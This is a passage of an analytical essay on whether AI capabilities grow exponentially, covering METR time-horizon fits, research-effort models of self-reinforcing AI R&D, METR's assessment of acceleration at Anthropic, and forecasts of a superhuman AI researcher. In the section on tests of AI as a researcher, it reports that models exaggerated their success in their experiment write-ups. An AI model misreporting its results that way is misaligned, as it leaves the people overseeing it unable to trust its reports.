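| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The comparison is unfair to METR's curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike METR's exponential, the single logistic was fitted to minimise the error used in the comparison. Ge and colleagues also scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and their two-part models have more parameters. A fairer test would include an exponential fitted to raw minutes.

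In the two-part logistic model, progress in base models reached its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and progress in reasoning would reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. On this account, bigger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning became the main driver as those gains faded. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off.

A theorem in the paper describes what happens when several S-curves multiply. Suppose there are k of them, with midpoints spaced evenly at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

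f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα),

where x is time, σ is the logistic function used in the ECI, and α is at least 2. Ge and colleagues prove that f goes through three phases:

- Up to x = 0, before any midpoint, every factor grows roughly like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx), which is ordinary exponential growth.
- Between the midpoints, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). Each factor that passes its midpoint stops contributing, so with four factors the growth rate falls from about 4 to 3, then 2, then 1.
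- After the last midpoint, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

The product can rise steeply for a long time and still stop rising. But in this simplified version the doubling time lengthens from the first midpoint onwards, whereas in METR's data it gets shorter after 2023. The fitted model avoids this contradiction because it includes reasoning as a new factor that starts only in 2024. A third factor could extend the growth in the same way, and Ge and colleagues agree that no one can predict from the data whether one will arrive. Kurzweil's chain of computing methods raises the same problem.

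### The ceiling and the models that followed

The paper doesn't give the ceiling of its single logistic curve, but we can estimate it, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is 6 June 2025. METR measured a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released 51 days before the midpoint, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released 33 days after it. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes at the midpoint, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes. The refit to five models gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes. If the curve were right, the horizon would never have gone much beyond three and a half hours.

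| Model | Tasks | Horizon (interval) | Compared with a 3.5-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Revised | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised | About 12 hours (5.3–66) | 3.4 times |
| Best public models, November 2026 | New, harder | Up to 27 hours | 7.7 times |

Only the top row uses the same tasks as the fit, and its interval extends well below the ceiling. The revised tasks tend to give higher readings for recent models. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 percent, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 5.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 is then just below the ceiling, and Claude Opus 4.6 is at more than twice the ceiling. The November models would fit under the original ceiling only if the revised tasks inflated horizons almost eightfold.

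The single logistic curve has therefore failed as a forecast, though Ge and colleagues offered it only to show how fragile such forecasts are. The two-part model has also done poorly so far, since it diverges from METR's trend in mid-2026 and METR found continued rapid growth in November 2026. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit all the data.

### How reliable the hours are

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, and timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an online essay, calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In the January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human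 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times in the November set are mostly estimates too.

Errors in these times affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, which moves the line up on a logarithmic scale but does not change its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

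An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such an error. If, for example, true times rose only as the 0.8 power of the recorded times, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.5 months, so growth would be slower but still exponential.

The estimates for the best models are also very imprecise, because few tasks are hard enough for them. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than ten times the lower end. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its revised task set. The November tasks raise that limit, but they rely more on guesses about how long humans take.

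Equal multiples of time also may not represent equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found direct evidence of uneven steps. He analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

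The leading models crossed that flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those two years may therefore overstate how much the models improved. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

### Work that a program cannot check

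METR's tasks are easier to define than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. They also require no knowledge of a particular company or project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the project might need much less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that models' results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of the horizons differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

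Automatic checking also makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks and grades to calculate a doubling time.

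### Measurements inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can avoid some of these problems by recording how their models do on real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, does this for its researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor) completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software.

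These results are much weaker than METR's horizons would suggest. A model with a 27-hour horizon and the success curve from the earlier example would complete about 87 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's 46 percent implies a 50 percent horizon of roughly two or three hours for real research work, about a tenth of METR's figure. The results also qualify a claim from September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced then that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim and the new results can both be true if success depends more on the kind of task than on its length.

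The author and investor Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), arguing that two kinds of forecast greatly overstate the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time at OpenAI and Google. One converts ECI scores into METR horizons. The other is AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI improves faster than exponentially. For the same models, the ECI conversion gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 are more than 100 times as long as either company's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

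For the best models of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. According to Naam, that is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Faisal, however, gives Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI as 16 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the conversion. METR's own November measurement was 27 hours at 50 percent success, and the horizon at 80 percent is always shorter. If it is a fifth as long, as in the earlier example, METR's 80 percent figure is a little over five hours, and the gap to OpenAI shrinks from 133-fold to about 27-fold. Naam's criticism therefore applies more strongly to people who extrapolate from METR's chart than to METR's measurements. He considers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic, which has published no comparable data,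 may be far ahead.

Another objection he discusses is that people sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the experiment is wrong. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On the same success curve as before, it reaches 94 percent only on tasks 25 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon on feasible tasks, whereas it reaches 80 percent on tasks five times shorter. The impossible tasks can therefore make the 80 percent horizon look five times shorter. This would also explain why OpenAI's shortfall is so much larger at 80 percent than at 50 percent.

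Impossible tasks can't explain slow growth, however, if their share stays the same, because they then shorten the horizon by a constant factor without changing its doubling time. A better explanation may be that researchers are assigning harder tasks. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work and that the agents succeeded more often. METR gives every model in a comparison the same tasks, whereas researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder problems, even among those that take two hours. Four months is also a short period. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would only slightly more than double in that time, and a change in the mix of tasks could hide much of that growth.

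Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, disputes the broader claim that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. He argues that models are a couple of years behind on other tasks but are also improving quickly at them. On a benchmark where models try to match experts' scores for more than a thousand conceptual arguments, they would reach the experts' level in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November.

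Todd's examples are good evidence that progress hasn't stopped, but most of them are scores with a fixed maximum, so they can't show whether progress is exponential. OpenAI's internal data could show this if the company kept a fixed sample of real assignments with feasible goals, recorded how long each one takes a person, and tested every new model on that sample.

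## Research effort and whether growth feeds itself

If improvements in a technology keep getting harder to find, it takes more and more researchers to keep its growth exponential. AI could change this by doing the research itself, because the supply of researchers would then grow as computers and algorithms improve.

### The effort behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose about 18-fold.

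To measure effort, they added up the research spending of some 30 chip makers and equipment suppliers, including Intel and Texas Instruments. For companies that also made other products, they used patents to estimate the share that went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the pay of highly educated workers to convert dollars into an equivalent number of researchers. They defined research productivity as percentage growth per unit of effort. Growth stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its initial level, halving about every ten years.

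One criticism is that this result depends on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so a unit of research effort added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the start. The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that the productivity of whole economies rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, so it may be wrong to expect constant effort to produce constant percentage growth. Another criticism is that chip companies also did research for other purposes, such as reducing power use and designing new products.

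Percentages are the right measure for a test of exponential growth, though. Spending on other purposes may well have inflated the 18-fold figure, but it would have to account for nearly all of the increase to overturn the result.

### A model of research that feeds itself

Let A be the level a technology has reached, such as transistors per chip or algorithmic efficiency, and let E be research effort. A simple model is

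growth rate of A = c · E / A^β,

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage growth. With β = 1, it brings half the percentage growth each time the level doubles.

If effort grows at a steady rate n, the technology settles into exponential growth at the rate n/β. The effort behind Moore's law grew about 6.7 percent a year and transistor counts about 35 percent (both with continuous compounding), so β was about 0.19. In the model, if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, growth would have slowed from 35 to 9 percent a year by 2014, and transistor counts per chip would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of three-million-fold.

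Now suppose that AI does all the research on algorithms, using a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Whether growth speeds up, slows down or stays steady depends on r = 1/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

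| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 256 years | 510 years | Linear |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2.4 years | 12 years | Fading |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years | Exponential |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 52 days | 35 months | Hyperbolic, infinite after 46 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months | Hyperbolic, infinite after 20.5 months |

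Hyperbolic growth would eventually end because algorithms and chips have limits. But it could bring enormous changes first, and a modest difference in r determines whether it does.

Kurzweil's 2001 model is the case r = 1. He assumed that computing speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, and called this conservative. It was conservative for transistors, because each unit of research effort added more of them over time. His other assumption, that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, fits the history much worse. Chips improved by a factor of millions, while the research effort behind them, which still depended on people, grew 18-fold.

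If r is below 1 but the stock of chips keeps growing, so that computing grows at a rate k, the efficiency of algorithms settles into exponential growth at the rate k/(β − 1). With r = 0.5, efficiency would eventually grow as fast as the computing available for research. Weak feedback can therefore support an exponential trend, but only while companies keep adding chips.

### How strong the feedback might be

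Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this kind of model to AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes that r is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

The rate at which software improves is uncertain. Forethought starts from Ho's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight months. Another estimate, that the cost of running a language model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months, also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought takes a value between the two and assumes that efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples every year.

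For steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every year, r is 2 under Forethought's assumption, 0.65 with Patel and Han's 1.57-fold growth, and 3.3 with Ho's more recent guess of tenfold growth. The published estimates of algorithmic progress are therefore consistent with either fading or runaway feedback.

Effort is hard to measure too. Counting only people leaves out the computing used for experiments, which has also grown quickly. Including it raises the estimated growth in effort and so lowers r. Part of the measured progress in algorithms also came from training larger models, so crediting all of it to researchers makes r too high. In a second Forethought study from 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each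 doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the one before if r were 0.4, and 39 percent less time if r were 3.6.

The amount of computing available for AI researchers' experiments may matter as much as r. Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally, so effort is the square root of their product. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, effort rises only 1.4-fold. The feedback then makes growth accelerate only if r is above 2. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. If the number of experiments grew in proportion to efficiency, the threshold would return to 1.

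That reply works best for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest improvements in algorithms brought much bigger gains at large scale, so small experiments could easily miss them. The slowest essential step could hold back the rest, as with memory and the links between chips.

Training takes time as well. A company whose AI researchers make a discovery every hour may still need months to train the next model. Better algorithms would help here too, by reducing the time needed to train a model of a given quality. Faster progress also makes long training runs less worthwhile. The formula that gave a best length of 8.6 months would give 4.3 months if progress were twice as fast. Training time would therefore slow the feedback but not necessarily stop it.

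### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These estimates can't settle the question, so evidence from inside an AI company is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not test itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

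The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the best scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

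Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026.

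Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be especially useful for estimating r.

The published evidence about AI's contribution is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said they used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

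A large gain for individual researchers is at least consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for total progress to double. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms. If algorithms used to provide half of it, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, and if they provided two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for algorithms. If labour and experiments are equally important and the number of experiments hasn't changed, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guesses that they now work about ten times as fast.

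Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that such a speedup could compound and lead to superintelligence within a year. By her own calculation, though, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than before, so AI would have to keep making researchers more productive just to hold progress at its new rate. If that help levelled off, progress would slow again.

### One speedup per company

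A rival explanation is that Anthropic is going through the same change that OpenAI went through a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an online thread begun in 2024, looks at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, with the first reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI's models set most of the records after the first change, and Anthropic's after the second.

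OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once, by a similar factor. If AI's help with research had added a second acceleration to the first, the records might now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speedups, with Anthropic adopting it later.

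The lower estimate for all developers fits this reading well. OpenAI's faster progress had already steepened the industry's trend before October 2025, so Anthropic's later speedup adds less to it. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted that the gains from expanding reinforcement learning would be temporary.

However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its scores sped up. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic expanded this training long after introducing it, which is plausible, but the published data can't confirm it. The explanation also accounts for a single change of pace better than for continued acceleration.

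Anthropic's unreleased models offer some evidence on that point. If we consider only public models, a jump with the first Mythos model, from Anthropic's most capable line, could account for most of the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at the faster pace. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.

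But a jump and a faster trend can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, and the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times as steep as before. The ratio was 1.69 when the new trend started ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research. The choice of models changes the result, and the errors in the scores are large. Epoch AI's older data also show both a jump and a faster trend. It compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results, and the best fit on three of four measures used separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

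Anthropic's acceleration is therefore probably real, but how much AI contributed to it is much less certain. A new training method can speed up progress for years without creating a feedback loop.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Researchers have directly tested whether AI can make the discoveries that such a loop depends on. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

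One discovery is a small sample, and human researchers also fail at most of what they try. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same task and budget. Still, the result suggests models were better at carrying out experiments than at finding an important new idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found the same weakness. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

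These failures are compatible with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing the code for people's ideas. But the model in which the number of researchers grows in proportion to A assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people have to choose the experiments and recognise the good results, the time they have available limits what the extra AI labour can achieve.

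### Two opposite conclusions

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself. He estimated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. If a strength of 1 is just enough, his estimate puts the present strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, far below the median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used for r. The two numbers may not measure quite the same thing, since r describes research done entirely by AI.

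Naam bases his case on the exponentially growing resources needed to maintain progress and on OpenAI's internal data about how its agents perform on real work. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's results are evidence against that observation, but they don't establish that the feedback can sustain itself. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

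The AI Futures Project drew the opposite conclusion from METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be at historical rates. This is consistent with METR's main estimate of 1.9 if only 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is counted. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of such a large speedup by November was below 4 percent.

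All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
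| Steady improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts agree partly because they use much of the same evidence. The figure of 1.7 depends on METR's guess about AI's share, and the main evidence for that guess is hidden. If the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers is right, the same 80 percent gives a speedup of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues also found that their full model gave a later date when they added an estimate that the speedup had been 1.2-fold in May.

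But several of their methods assume no further acceleration. AI could therefore automate research in 2027 even if progress stopped accelerating. Naam could still be right that the feedback would then fade, because how good AI has to be to replace researchers is a separate question from how much harder each later improvement will be to find.

### Telling a jump in the rate from a rising rate

Another year of scores would help distinguish the explanations. On METR's graph, Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before. The next table shows the expected gains after October 2026 if the rate falls back, stays the same, or keeps doubling every year.

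| Rate of progress after October 2026 | Gain after six months | Gain after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to 15 points a year | 7–8 points | 15 points |
| Stays at 29 points a year | 14–15 points | 29 points |
| Starts at 29 and doubles over the year | 17 points | 42 points |

After six months, the scores implied by a steady rate and a rising one differ by less than three points. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for single models in its own index are often three to five points wide, so one new record would not show which rate is correct. After a year the difference is 13 points, which should be visible if the benchmarks are still hard enough for the best models, but METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

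Even a steady gain of 29 points a year would be fast. If the index keeps its past relation to time horizons, time horizons would grow exponentially at that rate, and faster than exponentially if the rate kept rising.

Analysts should follow each company separately and date a model from when the company's staff could first use it. Combining companies can create an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The total for leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it increased. For the same reason, a second speedup at OpenAI without a new training method would be better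 evidence of feedback than another record by a company that is catching up.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, can help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other causes of the speedup. OpenAI published this loss for its models in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) did the same for Anthropic's in December. If reinforcement learning caused the whole speedup, loss should keep falling on its old trend while benchmark scores rise faster. If AI is speeding up research in general, loss should eventually fall faster too, by more than growth in training compute can explain. An unchanged trend would be weaker evidence than a faster fall, because AI might be speeding up research on reinforcement learning first.

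A company could test how much of the speedup AI causes by giving similar research teams the same computing budget and randomly assigning them either the newest model or one from a year earlier. If the teams with the newest model found larger improvements, the difference would directly measure AI's contribution. Repeating the experiment each year, with records of staff and computing, would show whether that contribution grows quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
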